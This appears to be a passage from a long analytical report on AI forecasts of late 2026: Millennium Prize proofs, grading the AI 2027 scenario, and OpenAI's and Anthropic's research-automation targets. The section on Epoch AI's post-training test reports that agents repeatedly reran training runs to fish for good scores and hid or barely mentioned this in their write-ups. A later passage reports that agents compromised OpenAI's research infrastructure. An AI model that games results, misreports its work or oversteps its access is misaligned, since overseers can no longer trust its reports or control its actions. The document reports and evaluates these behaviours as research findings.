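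The Clay Institute's rule could make poor predictions about AI look excellent. Mayland's 2% for 2027 will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004 if the institute's decision settles the question, but 0.96, close to the worst possible, if OpenAI's announcement does. Todd's 7% would score 0.005 or 0.86, respectively. He calls that estimate "woefully off", which is fair as a judgement about AI but would be wrong under the Clay rule. The panel's 20% for 2030 is also still undecided, because a proof would have to be published by the end of 2028 and then be accepted quickly.

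Whether AI did "substantially assist" is also a matter of judgment. LEAP would require five specialists to agree that AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Both 2026 results would probably pass. In the Riemann case, Alpöge guided the search but credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The Metaculus condition that AI operate "independently" is harder to meet. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's paper as joint work by mathematicians and AI models, and a judge could reasonably decide either way.

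"Formally verified" is the clearest wording, but people still have to check that the statement proved means the same as the problem mathematicians set out to solve. Lean confirms only that each step of the proof follows from the last.

### FrontierMath as an early warning

FrontierMath was an obvious indicator to watch. The problems in its easier tiers have known answers and resemble ones that might take a doctoral student several days. When LEAP's panel made its forecasts in 2025, the best score was 19%. The table gives each later score as the odds of a right answer, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

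| | Score | Doublings of the odds since 19% |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | 32% | 1.0 |
| Actual score at the end of 2025 | 40% | 1.5 |
| Public's median for 2030 | 50% | 2.1 |
| Experts' median for 2030 | 75% | 3.7 |
| Actual score by September 2026 | 94% | 6.1 |
| Todd's forecast for 2030 | 97% | 7.1 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, yet he forecast only one doubling by the end of 2026, and AI exceeded that a year early. The experts expected fewer than four doublings by 2030, but six occurred in about a year.

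The scores gave only months of warning before the prize results. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Erdős's about distances between points. The Navier–Stokes proof came in September, and by then the score had reached 94%. The model behind that proof was stronger than any on sale, so public scores understated what the company could do. The easier tiers are now saturated, so they are no guide to progress on the remaining prize problems.

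### Why the forecasts were late

Todd had suspected a large gap between hard problems with known answers and work that needs new insight, and many others drew the same distinction. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that after AI models solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it was still unclear whether they could do research. In an interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt called olympiad gold "a pretty good baseline" for the hardest problems AI could solve.

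Epoch AI keeps a list of 50 open problems. By August 2026, AI had solved only three of them, mostly less interesting ones, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The newsletter guessed that OpenAI's models succeeded on at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures they tried.

But a low success rate matters much less when a computer can reject the failures. OpenAI could run 10,000 agents for 88 hours, the equivalent of up to 100 years of continuous work by one agent, and needed only one valid proof. It could also try all six open problems and publish whichever it solved. If it had an independent 10% chance of solving each, it would have a 47% chance of solving at least one. The result surprised even OpenAI, whose researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

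Williams reports that, after the Navier–Stokes announcement, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came ten weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

### What carries over to other fields

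Lean checks proofs quickly and reliably, and developers can use the results both to train models and to filter the models' attempts. Few other kinds of work have a comparable check. When Cotra graded her 2026 forecasts on Planned Obsolescence in August, progress in mathematics was clearly ahead of them, while progress in logistics and video was roughly on track.

Even within mathematics, AI has done less well at the parts that Lean can't check. Buckmaster described the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him as "the most horrendous I have ever read". *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists the November results in order of how well mathematicians have "digested" them, with the Riemann proof last. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) had warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes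 could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He also expected little practical benefit, because engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their fluid simulations work.

People can also test discoveries in software security, by reproducing reported flaws. Reports of flaws have risen, and AI accounts for most of the increase in two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL. But *How much has discovery accelerated?* finds that reports of more severe flaws have generally accelerated less, and that lists of flaws attackers exploit have grown much more slowly. More discoveries therefore don't guarantee a matching rise in important ones.

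Progress in drug discovery takes much longer to test, because a new medicine has to go through trials in people and running more agents doesn't make patients respond sooner. A quarter of LEAP's experts expect drugs discovered with AI to earn most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expect them to earn less than 10%.

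## The AI 2027 scenario and its grading

The AI 2027 scenario is hard to judge as a whole because it contains dozens of dated claims about AI companies, governments and public opinion, and only some have come true. Its authors therefore grade it by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. In February 2026 they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August they raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

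### The story and its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind it. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In 2021 he published a similar story about the years up to 2026, which correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs.

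| Date in the story | Milestone |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents can order food or add up expenses, but they are unreliable and few people use them |
| Early 2026 | AI coding assistants make OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50% faster |
| Mid-2026 | China's government starts to merge the country's AI companies into one project |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs, and the stock market has risen 30% in a year |
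| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the speed of research on algorithms |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder |
| June 2027 | AI does most of the research, at ten times the normal speed |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is a superhuman AI researcher |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 is superintelligent |

A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of one, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. The company's research on algorithms speeds up only fourfold, because coding is not the only bottleneck and each extra coder adds less than the last.

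By June, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is ten times faster than normal, almost a year's worth every month. Overall AI progress is only about five times faster, because about half of it normally comes from growth in computing power, which does not speed up.

The authors were more confident about 2025 and 2026, for which they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, the scenario depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

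They also didn't expect the scenario to happen on schedule. Although 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, the authors' median estimates for a superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030, according to *AI 2027*. In Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander suggested treating the scenario as 80th-percentile fast, meaning that about four in five plausible futures would be slower. A grade somewhat below 100% therefore roughly matches the authors' predictions.

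### How the pace multiplier works

To grade a quantity, the authors compare how long it took to reach its current level in the story and in reality:

$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{months taken in the story}}{\text{months taken in reality}}$$

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, two months later. OpenAI took six months to reach that value, in October, so it moved at 2/6, or about 0.33x, of the scenario's pace.

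This simple sum gives a slightly lower grade for valuation than the 44% Lifland later reported. Valuations also move in jumps, when a company raises money. By the spring of 2026, private trades valued both OpenAI and Anthropic at about $1 trillion, and Lifland thought valuation was back on schedule. The grade therefore depends heavily on the date of the calculation, since it can go from 0.44x to about 1x within months.

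Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical predictions in February. The main results were:

| Quantity | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Two versions of the forecast | 1.04x the pace of one version, 0.66x the pace of the other |
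| Computing power | Rapid growth and larger training runs | Mostly on pace, but probably no run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
| Uplift in AI software research | Already noticeable in early 2025 | Reached that level only around the end of 2025 |

The SWE-bench forecast was clearly wrong. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% in a few months, but it reached only 74.5%. The predicted score was also very close to the test's practical ceiling of about 87%.

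The time horizon has two grades because AI 2027's original graph contained an error. METR's measurements were growing at 0.66x the pace of the curve on that graph, but at 1.04x the pace of a typical curve from the forecasting model behind it. Readers in April 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66x is the fairer grade for the published prediction. The 1.04x figure is a better measure of how good the forecasting model was, although the curve was chosen from among those in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

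Uplift scored lowest of these, at about 17%. It also matters most for the rest of the scenario, because nearly everything from January 2027 depends on AI speeding up AI research. The grade is low partly because the authors started from too high an estimate of how much AI was already helping. When they wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer with AI tools than without them.

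Some invented figures show how this affects the multiplier. Suppose uplift in the story rises from 1.2x to 1.5x in nine months, while real uplift rises from 1.0x to 1.2x. Real uplift has then only reached the story's starting level, so its measured pace is zero, even though it grew two-thirds as fast as predicted. AI Futures Project (2026), the authors' organisation, said in a reply to a reader that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh. The grade does understate how closely growth matched the predicted trend, but AI was less useful than the authors had thought, which delays the later milestones.

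### How the average changes the total

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. If each category counts equally, the result is between 58% and 66%. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the category method and reported "roughly 65%" because they think measures of what AI can do are more informative than measures of how many chips it uses. That choice is reasonable, and it gives a lower score than counting every prediction equally. Depending on the method, the same 15 results can give a figure as low as 58% or as high as 84%.

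*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the August estimate of 70% to 90%, but it covers a different list of predictions. It drops the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. It also stops grading the computing budget of China's leading company, for lack of data, and splits uplift into separate estimates for public and internal models. Because of these changes, the rise from 65% is weak evidence that AI had caught up with the scenario.

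The biggest miss in August was public salience, meaning how much ordinary people think about AI. AI 2027 had tied this prediction to one survey, which showed no change. The graders wondered whether this was the wrong measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. People who work on AI all day are badly placed to judge that, so the survey probably deserves more trust than their impression. Public attention doesn't make AI improve faster, so although salience belongs in a grade for the whole scenario, including it makes the multiplier a worse guide to when AI will automate coding.

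### Misses on China and security

The scenario's predictions without numbers can't be graded with a multiplier, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged in February that most of them were on pace for 2025. OpenAI did release an agent that could book a trip, and few people used it, while specialised coding agents did much better. Some of the correct claims were easy, and the authors admit that a long passage about how companies train a model's personality was already true when the scenario came out. They also noted that the race was closer than they had written, with the top American companies zero to two months apart.

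The section on mid-2026, titled "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. In it, China's leader brings AI research under state control and builds a huge data centre beside the world's largest nuclear power plant, and the merged project soon has almost half of the country's computing power for AI. In its August update, AI Futures Project concluded that this had probably not happened, because they would have heard about it. Two background details held up better. The best Chinese models were about seven months behind the American ones on the ECI, compared with six in the story, and 12% still seemed a reasonable guess for China's share of the world's computing power for AI.

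AI 2027 also missed on security. In the scenario, OpenBrain's security in mid-2026 is at level 3 on a RAND scale, which means it can withstand criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. The authors doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI deserve that rating, because neither company is secure against its own AI agents. The scale predates such agents, so it isn't clear how they should affect the rating. The companies may be doing better at the narrower task of protecting their models from theft.

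These two misses affect the scenario's later political plot, much of which results from China stealing Agent-2 in February 2027. Without a large Chinese project to use the stolen model, that plot would have to change even if AI improved exactly on schedule.

### The authors' own forecasts

By the end of 2025 the authors were forecasting the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. It is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

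| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The December forecasts were later than the ones published with the scenario, mainly because the authors had built a new forecasting model. The new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, because the authors assumed that AI would help researchers less before that point. Kokotajlo also cited slightly slower progress than he had expected.

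Three months later the forecasts moved about a year and a half earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons. METR's revised task suite showed faster growth in the time horizon, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Both were also impressed by how useful coding agents had become. Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February, nine months after its release.

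Kokotajlo had also assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year. This removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings his forecast forward by roughly six months at his new doubling time. So perhaps a third of his shift came from a changed judgement about what the milestone requires, not from a new measurement.

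In August the authors added two more ways of estimating the date, one based on coding uplift and the other on the leading company's revenue. Both gave dates close to the one from time horizons, which made Kokotajlo more confident. He then moved his median one month earlier because a pace of 75% would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because each author guessed the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge in a footnote that their existing views may have subconsciously biased their guesses. Lifland had also seen the result of a simple version of the uplift method before he chose his inputs for the full one. The pace multiplier isn't an independent check either, because the authors calculate it partly from time horizons, uplift and revenue.

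Lifland forecast a later date than the model did, to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. He had done the same in 2025, when the model's median was December 2028 and his own was 2030, and he still thinks 2030 was the better forecast. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasting in August, had a median of January 2029. He lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

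The medians alone don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Their medians have also stayed about two years apart in all three rounds, although the two men work together and see the same evidence. Since August, the forecasts have also been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so they would not have failed if the milestone came late because a government slowed the companies down.

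### What outsiders found

The first outside checks were favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found in the autumn that reality was about one month behind the scenario. The predictions it checked were only four or five months old, so progress was running at about 0.8 times the predicted pace.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) covers 53 predictions. Its author, who works on AI projects in Hamburg and has no connection with the scenario's team, uses AI agents to collect evidence every week and personally approves each change of status. In April 2026, 14 predictions were confirmed, three were ahead of schedule, ten were on track and four were behind. Another 13 were "emerging" and nine were not yet testable. The author counts 27 of the 53, or 51%, as at least on track. Excluding the emerging and not yet testable predictions raises the share to 27 of 31, or 87%. Both percentages give easy and hard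 predictions equal weight.

The tracker's author also thought that risks were arriving before the capabilities meant to produce them. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws although Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking. The author matched this to the scenario's description of Agent-2, set in early 2027, and so counted it as about a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matched it instead to a passage about Agent-1, set in late 2025, which would make it a few months late. The claimed pattern therefore depends a good deal on which passage the grader chooses, and a grader who wants to show that reality is ahead or behind can usually find a suitable one.

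FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to the scenario's original timeline forecasts, so it isn't a complete outsider, though its forecast was the most cautious of the group. Its review lists several parallels with real events. In the story, the US Department of Defense begins to hire OpenBrain directly in late 2026; Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Officials in the story also consider using an emergency powers law to take over rival companies' data centres, and in 2026 the department threatened to use the same law to make Anthropic remove safety restrictions.

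Other parallels are looser. In the scenario, some employees who worry about AI safety lose their jobs in May 2027. FutureSearch compares this to February 2026, when the defence secretary labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a decision that a federal judge later blocked. Both involve politics and AI safety, but a government dispute with a company is very different from employees losing their jobs. FutureSearch acknowledges that it can't measure how many details were right, and it notes that China had played little part in events. Although it called the parallels "unnerving", it moved its own forecast for a superhuman coder by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

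### Whether one speed can describe an accelerating story

The multiplier is most useful if it predicts later milestones. In the scenario, OpenBrain automates coding in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and Agent-5 arrives after 32 months. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 49 months, or December 2027 and May 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this calculation in February, then moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

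This calculation stretches the fast part of the scenario by as much as the slow part, which may not be right. At a pace of 0.75x, the world in mid-August 2026 was about where the scenario had put it in mid-April, four months behind. If it stays four months behind, AI will automate coding in May 2027 and become superintelligent in April 2028. If it keeps to 75% of the scenario's speed, the dates are August 2027 and October 2028. If AI speeds up research less than it does in the scenario, both sets of dates are too early. We can't yet tell which of these will happen, because the record so far comes almost entirely from the years for which AI 2027 extended existing trends.

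The pace multiplier measures how late a level arrives, so on an accelerating curve a system can be a few months late and many times less capable than predicted. Time horizons are an example. They were on pace in February by the more lenient of the two grades, and the curve used for that grade reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR measured just over three hours in May. To reach 120 hours by 31 December, the horizon would have to double about every six weeks. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach only about 14 hours, less than an eighth of the forecast. The pace could still come out at around 0.8x, because the curve passes 14 hours only a few months before it reaches 120.

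A single average can also hide a quantity that has begun to accelerate. Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI progress, was far behind the scenario in February. The average of 70% to 90% in August gave no sign that uplift, the most important quantity, might be about to overtake the scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put uplift at Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario by November. The February and November figures are different estimates of a quantity that is hard to measure, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

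### Authors as their own judges

There are several reasons to trust Lifland and Kokotajlo as graders. They published a spreadsheet with every numerical prediction and result, disclosed the error in their graph and chose the lower of two averages. One reader asked GPT-5.4 Pro for an estimate in March 2026 and got 70%, close to their figure, although their published grade may have influenced the model.

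The grading is weakest where nobody else can check it. The authors choose which predictions stay on the list and which passages count as on pace. They also estimate uplift themselves, and have already revised their view of its starting level once. One reader asked how they could grade a claim about the leading company when they hadn't said which company was leading. An outside judge with a fixed list would remove most of these problems. The revenue, valuation and benchmark grades would hardly change, because anyone can look up those figures.

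The same gap will matter more in 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps its superhuman coder to itself, and a real company could do the same for months. The Automated Coder is even harder to observe, because its definition depends on what a company would prefer in a situation it will never face. By contrast, the scenario's markers for the end of 2026 are mostly public, such as the leading company's $55 billion in annualised revenue and $2.5 trillion valuation. For the Automated Coder, the forecasters would need to name someone with access to the leading company's staff and records, and say in advance what that person would have to find.

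## OpenAI's targets for an automated researcher

OpenAI has set two dated targets for automating AI research. In a livestream in late October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was aiming for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself chose the goal, defined it, took the measurements and judged the result.

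### How the wording changed

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described both systems in the livestream. According to The Decoder, the intern would significantly speed up human research, while the 2028 system would be fully autonomous and able to run its own research projects. Altman did not specify what would count as the 2028 system. He said the goal was to have such a researcher by March 2028 and "define what that means rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

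When OpenAI announced that the intern existed, it defined it as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. Pachocki had described an intern that would help people get more research done, but this definition covers only what the system can do. A system could meet it without saving anyone time if checking its work took people as long as doing the work themselves. The definition also doesn't specify a success rate or a minimum number of multi-day tasks.

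OpenAI's claim is believable by the 2026 definition. In METR's November results, the best public models had a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours, or about three and a half working days, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

To show that the intern speeds up human research, OpenAI would need to measure how much faster people work with it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial that did this for two Anthropic models. People were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial covered only one task and compared the models with each other, so it can't show how much faster either group was than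 people without AI. OpenAI could run a similar experiment on its own staff, but its September post contains no comparable measurement.

The 2028 target has changed too. OpenAI now describes an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision". This may fit Pachocki's version, since a professor can supervise someone who runs independent projects. But a system that needs a person to correct its plan every few days would meet only the newer target.

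### What OpenAI measured

Most of the evidence in OpenAI's post is about how much its researchers use agents, and only the last two rows of this table are about how well the agents work.

| Figure | OpenAI's result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent time | 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026 | Input |
| Use per researcher, at the prices outside developers pay | Over $600 a day for the median researcher and over $7,000 at the 90th percentile | Input |
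| Experiments per active experimenter | In August, the highest since tracking began in January 2025 | Output |
| Success on researchers' tasks | Generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty | Quality |
| Human intervention | At least one in over half of successful tasks of four to eight hours | Quality |

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 of them come to about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. An hour spent on a dead end counts as much as an hour that produces a discovery. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly interprets the figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

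The spending figure has the same weakness, because it would rise if staff switched to a more expensive model for the same work. At $600 a day, the median researcher would use about $150,000 of AI in 250 working days. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who maintain its infrastructure.

The number of experiments measures output, but it includes experiments that teach nobody anything. OpenAI also notes that its computing power has grown a lot since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents.

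OpenAI calculated the success rates by using an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, leaving out cases where the outcome was unclear. The intervention figure covers only successes. If agents succeeded at 60% of the tasks that take a person four to eight hours (an invented figure), they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. These tasks take at most a day, while the definition of the intern mentions tasks of a few days, and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. The system could still count as an intern, since interns also need help, but these results suggest that agents were still a long way from running their own projects.

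The best evidence that the agents are useful may be less formal. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical help, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions have moved to another channel run by people. One team has stopped holding its help sessions.

OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up by less than these figures, because the work that AI can't do will take up more of people's time. If a researcher could do half of her work five times as fast and the rest at the same speed as before, she would finish all of it only about 1.7 times as fast.

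OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. When it sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of more than 60 research tasks, it found that high-level planning made up very little of the output. Measuring by volume of text understates planning, however, because a decision to drop a project takes a paragraph, while the code for one takes thousands of lines.

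### Can agents invent a training method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could do the inventive part of research. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had to devise a new method of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access. Its method had to beat a strong existing one, and Epoch AI compared the gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

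Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, while Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's result could generously be put at 35%, but its method made training much slower, so Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of training time. Sol seems to have achieved its small gain by copying techniques it had already learned.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the ones that happened to score well. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own at all. A company that used such agents would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents saved.

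Newer models did better, but probably because they already knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up. Even with the idea available, neither matched the original paper's results, so coming up with ideas isn't the only difficulty.

The comparison is hard for the agents because SDPO worked well enough to publish. Many human researchers with the same computing time would also have failed to find anything as good. The result suggests that agents can't yet replace the people behind a successful paper, but it is weaker evidence that they are worse than a typical researcher. It also comes from a single research problem.

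### Can agents answer an open question?

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested a wider range of research skills in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent. One question was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this procedure a shadow evaluation.

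The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with general-purpose agent software. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra money for graphics chips and full internet access. The authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 ("strong reject").

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired broken computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Their initial ideas were much like the human researchers', but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

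Both agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Their own reviewing agents never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The two agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the two agents had hidden or misrepresented results, unlike the agents in Epoch AI's experiment.

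If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their judgements to train agents, much as they use Lean to check mathematics, and progress could be rapid. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers can recognise good research or would reject any paper.

Two papers are a very small sample. An agent with a 30% chance of acceptance each time, which was the colleagues' median forecast, would still have both papers rejected about half the time. The very low scores are more informative than the number of rejections. The authors also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though they had many specific complaints. One author called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed attempts that no approach could work.

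Each agent had a budget of $500 a day, less than the median OpenAI researcher uses. More money probably wouldn't have fixed these two papers, because both agents left more than half of their budgets unspent. R&D World reports that when one experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent its full $3,000 in just over two days and had about 100 hours left that it couldn't use. It reproduced nearly all the same failures.

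Neither experiment refutes OpenAI's claim about its intern, because both tested work that OpenAI's definition leaves to people. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work are closer to an intern's job. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on regular tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards Epoch applies to people. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee.

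### Metrics for automated research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and recommends using several together, since each can mislead by itself. The table combines some of these metrics with the methods above.

| Metric | What it could show | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluation | Whether AI can answer open research questions well | Outside researchers with access to the model |
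| Randomised comparison | How much faster people work with a given AI | The company or outside researchers |
| Researchers' use of time | Which work people still do themselves | The company |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far people have handed over control | The company, perhaps reporting confidentially to a government |
| Number of researchers | Whether the company needs fewer people | Outsiders, from public sources |
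| Use of computing power | How much goes to research | Outsiders, roughly, from public sources |

The figures that outsiders can estimate are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI might hire more researchers because AI has made each one more productive, or keep the same number while AI takes over most of their work. The company's records of how staff spend their time would be much more informative, but Chan and colleagues expect them to take more effort to collect.

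### A test for March 2028

Pachocki's description of a system that runs independent research projects is specific enough to test. The resolution criteria could read: "By 31 March 2028, OpenAI has an AI system that can take the research questions from 20 unpublished AI papers and, with no human help on the research, produce papers, at least ten of which deserve acceptance at a leading conference." The judge would publish the result by the end of September 2028.

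Twenty papers are enough to distinguish a good system from a mediocre one. A system with a 25% chance of success on each paper would succeed on at least ten only about 1% of the time, while one with a 70% chance would do so about 98% of the time. The judge would have to choose the questions in advance and count every attempt. Otherwise OpenAI could report only its successes, which Kirgis and colleagues see as a weakness of testing AI systems by submitting their papers to ordinary conferences.

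Each system could have 30 days and $200,000 of model use per question, close to what an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile would use in that time. The whole test would then cost up to $4 million, not counting the experiments. A smaller budget would give OpenAI an easy excuse if its system failed.

The original authors should review the papers because they know the questions best. At least two other specialists should review them alongside the authors' own papers, without knowing which are by AI. Several reviewers are necessary because conference decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. The judge should also rerun the main experiments, given how Sol and Fable 5 reported theirs.

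The questions must be both unpublished and new to the system. Given the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof, the judge should exclude any paper whose authors used OpenAI's tools to work on it.

This test would not show whether the system can choose worthwhile questions, as a fully autonomous researcher must. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers judged the papers to be below main-conference standard and rated their novelty low. A stricter version of the 2028 test could let the system choose half of its questions, but reviewers would then have to judge whether those questions were worth asking, and they would disagree more.

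The criteria should also cover how to score the target if OpenAI pauses development for safety reasons. In July 2026 it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after agents compromised its research infrastructure, and it says it will slow or stop development again if it can't make its systems safe enough. The simplest rule is to count the target as missed if the system doesn't exist by the target date, whatever the reason. Forecasters who care only about what is technically possible can make their predictions conditional on no such pause.

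METR, Epoch AI or the group behind the shadow evaluations could run the test, but OpenAI's best system in March 2028 may not be on sale. OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, including a version that showed its full reasoning (METR, 2026). According to R&D World, METR concluded that the model did not make fully automated AI research possible. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. A judge of the 2028 target would need the right to publish a verdict without that approval. If OpenAI refused, the judge could test only the models on sale, and their failure wouldn't prove that OpenAI had missed its target.

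## Anthropic's threshold for AI speeding up AI research

Anthropic has set a threshold for how much faster its models improve because of AI, whereas OpenAI's targets describe what an automated researcher should be able to do. The threshold is part of the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of more capable models. In early November, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

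### What counts as crossing it

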